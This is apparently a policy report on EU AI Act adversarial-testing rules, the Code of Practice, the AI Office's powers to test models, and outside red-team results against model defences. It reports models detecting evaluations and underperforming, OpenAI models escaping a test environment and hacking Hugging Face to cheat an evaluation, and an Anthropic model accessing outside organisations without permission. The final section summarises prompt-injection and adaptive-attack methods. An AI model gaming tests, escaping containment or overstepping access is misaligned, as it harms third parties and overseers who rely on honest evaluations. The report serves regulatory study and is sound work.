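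Testing a deployed product reveals whether it differs from the version the provider tested. A tester who uses an ordinary customer account gets the same version, settings and filters as the public, just as the West Virginia team drove cars that customers could buy. The EU's AI Office, which can evaluate the largest models itself, could use such tests to check that a provider's results apply to the product on sale. The model may still recognise the questions as a test, so they also need to be realistic.

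Comparing test results with usage data can reveal a distortion even when its cause is unknown. The EU does something like this for plug-in hybrid cars. Studies found that their real carbon dioxide emissions differed greatly from the official figures, and the Commission is using fuel data recorded on board to revise its assumptions. An AI company could compare how often its model refuses a certain type of harmful request in tests and in real conversations. If the model refuses 95% in tests and 80% in use, the company should find out why before it relies on the test.

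Such a comparison needs care because real users ask different questions and successful jailbreaks may go unnoticed in the records. The company also controls the data, and privacy limits what it can share. The comparison is therefore better for detecting a large discrepancy than for measuring the attack success rate accurately. It would be more persuasive if an external evaluator chose the sample and checked how the conversations were classified.

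AI testers can also reduce the model's awareness of being tested directly and see whether its behaviour changes. Apollo Research (2026) argues that external evaluators need access to models' internals partly for this purpose, and notes that evaluators tested Claude Mythos Preview in this way. The method could supply the comparison that cheema found missing from Anthropic's report. However, a model that no longer mentions the test may still recognise it, and the intervention may alter other behaviour. Evaluators also need the company's cooperation or a legal right to the access, whereas the West Virginia team could expose Volkswagen with three ordinary cars and portable instruments.

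## What the EU AI Act requires model providers to test

The AI Act requires companies that offer the most capable AI models in the European Union to carry out adversarial testing, which means attacking their own models. The Act calls these companies "providers" and the models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It covers the testing in half a sentence. The details are in the voluntary Code of Practice, which most of the leading American and European providers have signed.

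### Half a sentence in Article 55

Article 55(1)(a), as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to evaluate their models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to identify and mitigate systemic risks.

Evaluations range from written virology quizzes to simulated break-ins at computer networks. Adversarial testing is the only method the clause specifies, so a provider that used only quizzes would break the law.

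The Act requires tests to be both standardised and state of the art, which is hard to achieve fully. A standard set of jailbreaks lets the regulator compare two models, but providers become familiar with the set and can train their models to resist it. The newest attacks often haven't been standardised yet. As the false road signs showed, a system that resists an old attack may still fail against a new one. The Act doesn't settle which requirement takes priority.

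The Act also requires adversarial testing only for the purpose of identifying and mitigating systemic risks. A jailbreak that makes a chatbot insult a customer isn't a systemic risk, so a provider that advertises a model as resistant to jailbreaks is claiming more than the Act requires it to test.

Recital 114, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, adds that providers should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". This can include "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate, so outside testers are optional. Recitals help courts and officials interpret a law but don't create duties of their own.

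The duty to document is more specific. *Annex XI* (Future of Life Institute edition) requires the provider to document its evaluation strategies, results, criteria and metrics, and how it looked for the model's limitations. "Where applicable", the provider must also describe in detail its measures for internal or external adversarial testing. Since Article 55 requires adversarial testing of every model in this category, that description should always be required. But *Article 53* (European Commission edition) requires the provider to hand over this documentation only if the AI Office or a national authority requests it.

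The Act sets no minimum number of hours or attackers for adversarial testing. One provider might pay ten specialists to attack its model for a month, while another runs a published list of jailbreaks over a weekend. The regulator could still object that the second provider's testing falls short of the state of the art. The Act also sets no attack success rate above which a provider must keep its model off the market, and it doesn't require an independent tester or the publication of results.

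### How the Code turns the clause into a procedure

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) answers some of these questions in its chapter on safety and security, which sets out the procedure. The European Commission had appointed Samwald, Bengio and their colleagues as independent experts to lead the drafting. In a statement accompanying the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, they say they wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers and warn that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years.

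A provider that signs first writes a safety framework, which explains how it will judge and reduce risks. Before it releases a model, it then goes through these steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The provider must also look for others.
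2. It writes scenarios for each risk, evaluates the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It tests whether its safeguards hold under attack.
4. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. If the risk isn't acceptable, it withholds or restricts the model, improves the safeguards and repeats the assessment.
6. It sends a report to the AI Office.

The evaluations in the second step must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that the results fairly indicate how the model behaves outside the test, which evaluation awareness can undermine. The Code's definition of deception includes "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing", and its examples of good method include techniques that reduce a model's ability to evade oversight. A provider that learned its model recognised most of the tests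 would need to check whether this had changed the results before it could credibly call them rigorous.

Testers must also bring out everything the model can do, which the Code calls elicitation. They might give it more computing time, better tools or extra training. The number of attempts also affects the result. A model that completes a dangerous task 30% of the time will succeed at least once in five independent attempts 83% of the time. The Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the practices of eight companies with the Code. The practices it records include counting results over five attempts and setting flexible limits on the length of the model's work.

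The Code comes closest to a standard for the attacker's effort when it requires testers to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors relevant to" the provider's scenario. If the scenario features a well-funded criminal group, the testers need comparable skill and tools. But the provider writes the scenario, and if it chooses a lone amateur, a much weaker attack satisfies the requirement. Carmakers have similar freedom when they rate the feasibility of an attack.

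The Code is unusually specific about testers' resources. Testers should have access to the model's internal workings where appropriate, and to the version "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented". The Code also states that, for testing time, "at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks". By comparison, the Italian procedure for vehicles allows two days to repeat a carmaker's tests.

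### Testing the safeguards

A model's dangerous abilities matter less if safeguards keep the public from using them, so those safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". In a fine-tuning attack, someone trains the model further on examples of complying with harmful requests until it stops refusing them.

The more a provider's decision to release a model relies on a safeguard, the more thoroughly the provider must test that safeguard. Suppose one model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, even after weeks of elicitation with its refusals removed. Jailbreaking this model would gain an attacker little, so a light test of its refusals is reasonable. If a second model could give an expert useful help, the case for releasing it depends on its filters and refusals, and the provider must attack them hard. This is a sensible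 use of limited time, but a provider that underestimates a model's abilities will also test its safeguards too lightly.

The provider then compares the risk with criteria from its own framework, usually tiers of model capability with a safety margin. The margin must allow for weak elicitation and for the chance that someone bypasses the safeguards. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. It argues that setting the criteria in advance at least stops them from relaxing their standards as a release approaches. However, a provider can still revise its framework, as long as it records the change and gives the AI Office the new version.

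The word "sufficiently" therefore has no numerical definition. If attackers get past a filter in 5% of attempts, one provider may delay its model while another releases a model with the same result, and both may be following the Code.

### The report to the AI Office

The report must justify the decision to release the model and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from the fully elicited model. It must include all relevant evaluation results, so the provider cannot file only the best of several runs, though the provider still judges which results are relevant.

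The provider must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see how the provider scored them. If the provider had mislabelled one output in ten, five random samples would include a mislabelled one only 41% of the time. With 50 samples the chance rises above 99%, so the AI Office's right to ask for more is valuable.

The AI Office should have the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may send the full report up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, the provider must send an interim report that gives the reasons for the release but need not include the evaluation results behind them. Customers could therefore use a model for three weeks before the AI Office sees how the provider tested it against attacks.

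Outsiders see much less, because providers must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and may remove sensitive details. Some secrecy is justified, since a list of successful jailbreaks would help attackers, but CSET regards the limited disclosure as a significant loss of public scrutiny.

*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) describes how OpenAI explained the match between its safety work and the Code just before enforcement began. A published account like this can connect a company's practices with the Code's requirements, but readers would need the test records to judge how hard anyone had tried to break the model.

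Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 goes further by reporting how often awareness of being tested shaped the model's choices, but it gives little indication of whether that awareness made the model look safer. Under the Code, which Anthropic has signed, the AI Office, but not the public, can ask for enough random transcripts to find out.

### When outsiders must test the model

Providers that sign the Code must also have independent external evaluators assess the model for each systemic risk, in addition to their own teams (Appendix 3.5). These evaluators must be financially and operationally independent of the provider and free to reach their own conclusions. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on an AI Office workshop about their qualifications and independence. The provider must give them adequate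 access, information and time, the same as its own testers receive, and may not store or analyse their test runs without permission.

A provider is exempt from using external evaluators only if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model, or if it has searched properly and failed to appoint anyone qualified.

The Code doesn't require anyone to have shown that a reference model is safe. Any model that went on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 can qualify. A later model can qualify once its provider has completed the assessment and judged the risk acceptable, and the AI Office has received the report, even if the Office hasn't approved it or finished reading it. The provider must also know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

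Suppose a provider released a large model, A, in the spring, after outside specialists had spent four weeks attacking it. In the autumn it wants to release B, a cheaper model with new refusal training. It runs short benchmarks on both, with a margin of error of one point:

| Benchmark (invented scores) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 71 | 70 |
| Dangerous biology | 58 | 57 |
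| Cyber-attack skills | 44 | 49 |

For biology, B scores no higher than A, and the provider foresees no new kind of misuse. B can count as similarly safe, so no outsider needs to test it for this risk. For cyber-attacks, B scores five points higher. The provider must bring in external evaluators for that risk unless it can show that the increase is minor and does not materially affect the risk.

Now suppose that the new refusal training is worse than the old, and attackers get dangerous biology answers from A in 3% of attempts and from B in 15%. The benchmarks won't reveal this, because they measure what the model can do rather than how well its safeguards hold. The exemption's third condition might help. It requires that the provider know of no difference in safeguards that it could reasonably expect to increase the risk materially. The provider still has to attack B's safeguards itself,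 and B loses the exemption if the provider's team finds the weakness. Otherwise B keeps the exemption, and no outsider has to test the safeguards before release.

So the exemption is least reliable when the provider's own attacks have missed something, which is also when an outside test would add most. Model B can then become the reference model for model C. The models' abilities can't rise much along such a chain because the Code requires a comparison of ability scores at each step, but it requires no comparable score for the safeguards.

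The exemption is still reasonable, because qualified evaluators are scarce and a provider may release several minor versions of a model in a year. A new flagship model will usually score well above its predecessor on general ability and so fail the exemption's comparison for every risk. The rule therefore concentrates outside testing on the models with the most new capability. Running a short, standard jailbreak test on both the old and the new model would close much of the remaining gap with little extra work.

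The other exemption applies when a provider searches for outside testers and finds none. The Code gives the example of an early public call that stays open for 20 business days. With another 20 for the tests, a provider should allow at least eight weeks. If it finds nobody, it may release the model, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the missing test in its report. A provider could also fail to find anyone because it offered unattractive terms, so the AI Office would need to check those terms as well as who applied.

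After release, providers must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. Providers may not retaliate against evaluators who act responsibly, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This is the Code's best provision for producing public evidence, although the "similarly safe" exemption applies to it too.

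### Who signed, and what the others must do

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 28 organisations that have signed the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, along with many smaller companies that are unlikely to train models in the systemic risk category. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai aren't on the list.

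Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the EU AI Act code of practice (MLex, *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice*, 2025). ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* reports that Meta cited "legal uncertainties" and accused the EU of overreach, and that companies outside the code might face more scrutiny.

A provider that refuses to sign the code of practice must still test its models. Under Article 55(2), a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission. Signing makes the most practical difference to whether a provider must use external evaluators. A signatory must use them unless it is exempt, whereas a non-signatory can point out that the Act doesn't require them and that Recital 114 accepts internal testing. The non-signatory would then have to convince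 the Commission that its internal tests were adequate.

Signing the Code doesn't prove compliance either. The Code itself states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Under Article 55(2), regulators presume compliance only for providers that follow a European harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. This contradicts CSET's statement that signatories would enjoy a "presumption of conformity".

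A harmonised standard for model evaluation would eventually take over the Code's role and partly define the "standardised protocols" in Article 55. None seems to have done so by late 2026. The Commission's 27 July edition of the Act still lets providers rely on codes "until a harmonised standard is published". On 24 August, the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions on Article 55 for those with systemic-risk models. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, infers in the December article *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expects providers to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

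The Code has thus become the standard even for companies that rejected it, and outside groups use it in the same way. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight companies, including Meta and the three Chinese developers, with the Code's rules on external evaluators. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has published a sample safety framework, based on the Code, that any developer may copy. Templates like this spread good practice, but they also make a convincing framework easier to write, so a well-written one becomes weaker evidence that the developer's model is robust.

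### Compared with a car's cyber security approval

A carmaker and an AI provider both look for the risks, choose the protection and test whether it works, and a public authority then reads about it. The details differ in ways that favour sometimes one system and sometimes the other:

| | Vehicle cyber security (UN Regulation No. 155) | AI Act with the Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Starting list of risks | Annex 5 threats, plus any other relevant risk | Four compulsory risks, plus others the provider identifies |
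| Duty to test protection | "Appropriate and sufficient testing" by the maker | Adversarial testing by the provider |
| Independent attack before sale | Not required | Required by the Code, with two exemptions |
| Time for testers | Not specified | Usually at least 20 business days |
| Authority's own check of the product | Must confirm a sample of measures on a vehicle | None required |
| Authority's consent before sale | Required | Not required |
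| Regular reporting after sale | At least once a year | At least every six months for the most capable models, unless an exception applies |

The rules for AI address attacks better than the rules for vehicles do. They explicitly cover adversarial testing, jailbreaks and fine-tuning, so a provider can't argue that an attack through the model's ordinary input falls outside the rules. A carmaker might make that argument about a sticker on a road sign.

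The vehicle rules require more of the authority. A technical service would confirm that a sample of a car's measures are in place, but nobody at the AI Office has to confirm before a model's release that a promised input filter is switched on. A carmaker also needs approval before it can sell a car, while an AI provider decides for itself whether to release a model. The AI Office can demand information and test models, but these powers don't hold up a release. It can also get access late, and Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) covers one such case. When the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, which Uuk (2026) lists among November's developments in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the incidents had already happened.

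An approval step would give officials leverage, because a provider waiting for permission has a strong reason to answer questions quickly and run another test. It wouldn't add much evidence if officials only read the provider's file more carefully.

### The case for letting providers test

Providers have the best access to their models. They can examine a model's internal workings, remove its refusals and retrain it without sending its parameters to anyone, which avoids the risk of theft in transit. They also employ many of the people who understand these systems best. When the Code appeared, its drafters praised the AI Office's technical staff but thought there were far too few of them, and recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 people.

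Testing by the provider is also faster. A provider can attack a model during training, repair a weakness the same week and attack it again. Car designs stay in production for years, but providers update their models often, and requiring outside approval for every update would either delay repairs or become a formality. Providers also have reason to test well, because a jailbreak that spreads on the day of release is expensive and embarrassing.

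These strong reasons for providers to test their models are weaker as reasons for them to be the only testers. The Code requires providers to give external evaluators adequate access and time, so outsiders can work with much of what the internal team has. Four weeks of outside testing is also short compared with the time it takes to develop a flagship model, and it can overlap with other release preparations.

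The main limit of internal testing is that outsiders can't easily interpret an unsuccessful attack. The safeguards may be strong, or the team may have chosen familiar methods or stopped when the release date arrived. An internal team is still well placed to find and reduce risks, as Article 55 requires, because every successful attack gives it something to repair. CSET notes that commercial interests could easily interfere with caution, and cites a finding from before the Code applied that fewer than half of the companies reviewed reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. The Code should have improved on that. But a provider's employees may also share its blind spots, so even an honest team that fully reports every attack it tried may miss one that works.

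## The AI Office's power to test models itself

An outsider who attacks a model may find weaknesses that the provider's own team missed. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of the largest models, has had the power to demand access to a model and test it this way. If the results are bad enough, it can require the provider to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. In the first four months, it seems to have used only its mildest power, asking for information.

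### From a request for documents to a fine

The European Commission's edition of the AI Act sets out these powers in *Article 91* on information, *Article 92* on evaluations, *Article 93* on corrective measures and *Article 101* on fines.

| Provision | When the Commission can use it | What it can demand or impose |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | To assess compliance, or when its scientific panel of independent experts makes a substantiated request | The provider's records, including those on adversarial testing, and any other necessary information |
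| Article 92 | When that information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks | Access to the model for testing |
| Article 93 | When necessary and appropriate | Compliance with certain duties, measures to reduce a risk, or restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model |
| Article 101 | When a provider intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds information or access, or ignores a corrective measure | Up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

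The AI Office must ask for documents before it tests a model to check whether a provider complies with the Act, but not before it tests one to investigate a systemic risk. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a formal alert from the scientific panel as the trigger for a systemic-risk investigation, but the Act allows these evaluations "in particular" after an alert, so the office can also act without one. It must consult the AI Board, which brings together the member states, but it doesn't need evidence that the provider has done anything wrong.

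The article on corrective measures lets the Commission ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which include the general duty to keep documentation, but oddly omits Article 55, which contains the duty to carry out adversarial testing. If a provider's jailbreak tests were too weak, the Commission couldn't use this clause to ask for better ones. It could fine the provider for breaking Article 55, or ask it to withdraw the model. To require specific safeguards, the Commission would normally have to test the model itself and find serious and substantiated grounds for concern about a systemic risk. The provider can also offer safeguards during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can then make them binding.

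Refusing access to a model is itself an offence, so the Commission could fine a provider for it without showing that the model was dangerous. For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

This procedure could take longer than a model stays in use. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026) that a provider can simply say it has shut down the model and now uses another.

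The Commission can act faster in an emergency. If it finds at first sight that a provider has broken the Act, and there is an urgent risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market. This power comes from the procedural rules the Commission adopted in July 2026. A provider might challenge the power in court, because none of the four articles mentions interim measures.

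### Access as deep as an employee's

The Act itself briefly describes access as being through an API (the interface that lets outside software send requests to a model) or other technical means, including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) goes much further, allowing the Commission to demand access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and to the computers that run it. This access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". The regulation entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

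The Commission can also set minimum requirements for the speed and volume of requests, which can decide the result of an attack test. If a jailbreak works once in every 1,000 attempts, testers have a 39% chance of seeing it work at least once in 500 attempts and a 99% chance in 5,000. A provider could make its model look more robust by limiting the number of requests. The regulation forbids technical constraints that materially impede an evaluation.

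Testers may also inspect and change the system's state while they interact with the model. This would let them reduce the model's awareness of being tested without needing the company's agreement.

The Commission can make the provider switch off logging of the tests where the integrity or confidentiality of an evaluation requires it. A provider that could read the logs would see which attacks the officials had tried, and could train its filters to block exactly those before a second test. The model would then pass the second test without being much more robust.

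Providers can reasonably object that this is dangerous, because someone who copies a model's weights can run it without the provider's filters, and a company that has switched off its logs may not notice the theft. The regulation requires the Commission to check outside experts' security arrangements before appointing them, and the experts must maintain those arrangements throughout. Logging can also continue wherever it wouldn't compromise the evaluation. For most jailbreak tests, testers need many attempts and the real filters much more than a copy of the weights, so the Commission could often avoid the riskiest form of access.

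### Models that nobody can buy yet

Testing a model would be most useful before the public can use it, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Office's powers apply that early. The Commission told Soares that providers' duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement", which would include a model still under development. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, points out that the Act is product legislation built around concepts such as placing a product on the market. Gori sees no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing.

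The procedural rules give the Commission's view some support. An interim measure that keeps a model off the market makes sense only if the Commission can act before release. But those rules can't settle what the Act itself means, and a court may have to decide.

The question became urgent in the summer of 2026, when models did harm while their developers were still testing them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes how two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on their evaluation. If the AI Office could examine only models on the market, it could not examine models like these until the most dangerous stage of testing was over.

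### What the Commission has done since August

Mätzler dates the AI Office's first requests for information to 24 August. Some accounts say 29 August, but that can't be right, because Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) and Borak (2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*) both reported on the requests on 26 August. The Commission confirmed them publicly on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

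Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the requests required more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with copyright rules. She said the safety questions went only to some developers of the most advanced models, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some providers, so far fewer companies may have had to answer them.

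These questions covered how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model's use after release. The question about external evaluators is the most relevant to robustness. If a provider gave them only three days and a heavily restricted account, an honest answer would show that their failure to break the model was weak evidence of its robustness. But the officials would still be checking a document, the company's description of its tests.

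In October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after cyber-attacks by AI systems that had got out of control. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office first reviewed documents the two companies had volunteered and judged them insufficient. The requests concerned the Hugging Face attack and a case in which an Anthropic model accessed three outside organisations without permission. These may have been the August requests or new ones, since Virkkunen described their subjects in almost the same terms.

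The AI Office doesn't appear to have opened an evaluation under Article 92. Soares in September, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) in October and Mätzler in December mention investigations or requests for information in their accounts of the enforcement, but no such evaluation. The office could have started one quietly, because Article 92 doesn't require an announcement. If the companies' formal answers are also insufficient, the office will have met the condition for testing their models to check compliance.

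The slow start is partly deliberate. The European Commission's Q&A page, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, describes technical talks with providers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers reserved for when talks aren't enough. Talks can fix a problem in days, whereas a formal case could take months. But in talks, the office learns mainly what the provider knows and chooses to mention. Soares reports that OpenAI failed to file a required report on a May incident in which its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software.

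### Thirty-six people and the experts they can hire

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan. Agence Europe, a Brussels news agency, had earlier reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The two figures may count slightly different groups, but both are well below the 100 people that the drafters of the Code of Practice recommended for the safety unit. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that the EU was expanding the office with a new enforcement team. Mätzler notes that the office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

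By a rough calculation, 36 people could do little testing alone. If the office assigned four people to each of the Code's four compulsory risks for the 20 business days that the Code considers appropriate, testing one model would occupy 16 people, nearly half the unit. They would have to put aside much of their other work, such as reading providers' reports. Several large providers may also release models in the same season.

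The Commission can appoint outside experts to test models on its behalf. It can choose members of the scientific panel directly, draw on a standing list after a public call, or award contracts through the EU's normal procurement procedures. It isn't clear how much testing the Commission has contracted so far. The regulation doesn't specify who pays for computing time, which could become expensive if testers need thousands of long attempts.

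Finding independent experts may be harder than paying them. The Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider, and whether they have had contracts with one in at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider the expert's earlier work for the Commission. People who can break the most advanced models often learned how by working for the companies that make them, so a strict ban on past contracts would probably exclude many of the best candidates. The regulation avoids this by making past contracts a factor to weigh. A provider can object to an expert it considers biased or unqualified, but the Commission decides.

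The AI Office is also developing a way to score the external evaluators that providers hire under the Code. On 15 July 2026 it discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission reports that they broadly welcomed it but wanted clearer criteria for financial and managerial independence. Those criteria are hard to set when an evaluator's income comes from the companies it assesses. For example, an evaluator that earned 60% of its income from one provider would feel pressure to keep the contract even if the provider never threatened to end it.

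A public score could give evaluators a reputation to protect. Under the Code, a provider is exempt from outside testing if it searches for a qualified evaluator and finds none, and public scores could make that harder to claim. But a high passing score might leave only a few approved organisations, and providers could become as familiar with their methods as with a standard set of jailbreaks. The office could reduce this risk by scoring each skill separately, so that a small team that excels at cyber-attacks could qualify to test for cyber risk alone.

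### Evaluators who work inside the company

Most external tests last a few weeks and cover one model. In an embedded evaluation, independent evaluators have employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published in November 2026, invites experts to an online workshop on embedded evaluations in January 2027.

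Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, according to Martino Lena. Anthropic has committed to embedded evaluators, only days after it declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. Both decisions may have been sensible, but they show how much voluntary access depends on a company's choices at the time.

The Commission's call cites a white paper by the AI governance research centre GovAI, a public letter from the AI Evaluator Forum proposing minimum conditions, and a set of principles published by Apollo Research. The Commission's questions for the workshop cover the issues that such proposals need to address, especially access, duration and publication.

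The Commission asks whether evaluators should have access to training data, incident records and models that only employees use, and whether they should get advance notice of new training methods. Advance notice would be especially useful because evaluators who know that a company is about to change how it trains its model to refuse requests can test the refusals before and after the change. An outsider who receives only the finished model can't make this comparison.

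An evaluator might work at a company continuously, stay for a fixed term, or visit regularly. Someone who stays for a year learns where the weak points are and can see problems that the company has fixed before release. They also make friends there and may hope to be hired. The Commission therefore raises the possibility of rotating individual evaluators and of cooling-off periods between roles. Regular visits by changing teams would preserve more independence, but each new team would spend part of its visit learning how the company works.

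Publication is the most contentious of the three. Companies have good reason to withhold a working jailbreak or a detail that would help a competitor. The Commission asks when a provider may remove or delay material, and whether reports should state that something is missing and whether it affects the conclusions. It also asks whether evaluators should be able to publish what access they requested but didn't get. Publishing this would reveal few company secrets and would help readers judge the results. For instance, readers would give much less weight to "we found no successful jailbreak" if they knew that the evaluators never saw the filter's settings.

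### What METR saw that the public did not

An October 2026 review by the evaluation organisation METR shows how access can change a conclusion. Anthropic had published a risk report claiming that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developers didn't intend, was low for its models. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because their training or the company's safeguards would prevent it.

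METR's reasoning gives little support for confidence in the safeguards, even if the verdict alone might seem reassuring. If the risk is low because the model's abilities are limited, the conclusion may not hold for the next, more capable model. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, which led METR to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who had read only the public version would therefore have been too confident in this safeguard, even if everything in that version was true. METR could report its change of view without publishing the examples, so confidentiality need not prevent an evaluator from warning the public.

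However, METR was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk, so a dangerous model might have had almost as good a chance of a favourable review as a safe one. METR reviewed a company's evidence and arguments, and access to more of that evidence improved the document check. METR would have had to try to defeat the safeguards to test whether they worked.

Evaluators also need to know how a company has scored its results. Martino Lena gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which sometimes refused dangerous tasks during tests of its abilities. OpenAI counted those refusals as successes, assuming the model could have done the tasks. That is cautious when measuring ability, but an evaluator could mistake the score for a record of completed tasks. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which providers make such choices and require them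 to explain each choice.

### Whether an unused power still has an effect

The clearest sign that the AI Office's power to test models might influence developers is Anthropic's decision to give the EU access to its Mythos model. The company had resisted for months. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, a Commission spokesperson warned that the AI Office would ensure it received access, if needed, once its powers began in August. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in June. The approaching deadline may have persuaded it. But OpenAI had already offered the Commission access to one of its models, and Anthropic was also under political pressure, so the timing alone doesn't show that the new law persuaded Anthropic.

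An unused power should work better against refusals than against careless testing, because the Commission can see a refusal immediately. Take the company with a turnover of €20 billion again, and suppose it expects any fine to be €60 million, a tenth of the maximum. If it refuses access, it can be fairly sure of a case. If it only tests its safeguards badly, the office first has to choose its model for an evaluation and then find the weakness:

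expected fine = chance of an evaluation × chance that it reveals a breach × size of the fine

With a 5% chance of an evaluation and a 50% chance that it reveals a breach, the expected fine is €1.5 million. Delaying a major model by a month to test it against further attacks could easily cost such a company more. The risk of having to withdraw a model and the embarrassment of a public finding would add to the deterrent, but they too depend on the office carrying out tests.

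Providers probably have good reason to answer the AI Office's letters and give it access to their models when it asks. They have much less reason to fear that it will find a weakness their own team missed, and outsiders have no grounds for treating the lack of an official finding as evidence that a model is robust. EU vehicle rules require each country to test a minimum number of cars on the market every year, but the AI Act sets no minimum for models. The office could change providers' expectations without a new law, because the Act already lets it test a model to investigate a systemic risk. Testing two of ten flagship models a year, without announcing which, would raise the chance of an evaluation in the example from 5% to 20% and the expected fine to €6 million.

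## What outside attackers found in frontier models' safeguards

University researchers, a British government institute and hobbyists competing for prizes have attacked frontier models' safeguards for years, though the AI Office may not yet have done so. The results vary enormously depending on who attacks. One defence stopped 98% of the attacks in its developers' tests but only 4% in a later team's tests, so a report that a model resisted attack means little unless it describes who attacked the model and how.

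### Twelve defences under stronger attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences for language models. Some of these defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, and others are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads during a task, such as an email or a web page. The printed sign that told a robotic car to drive on worked similarly.

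Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates close to zero. Developers in this field usually test against a fixed set of known attacks, or a general attack program not adjusted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks. In most of their tests, a language model generated an attack, received the defended system's response, and used it to revise the attack.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
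|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | 95% or more |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 95% or more |
| RPO | Adds a safety instruction tuned against known attacks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
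| Protect AI | Screens text with a separate detector | 90% or more |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a separate detector | 90% or more |
| Model Armor | Screens text with a separate detector | 90% or more |
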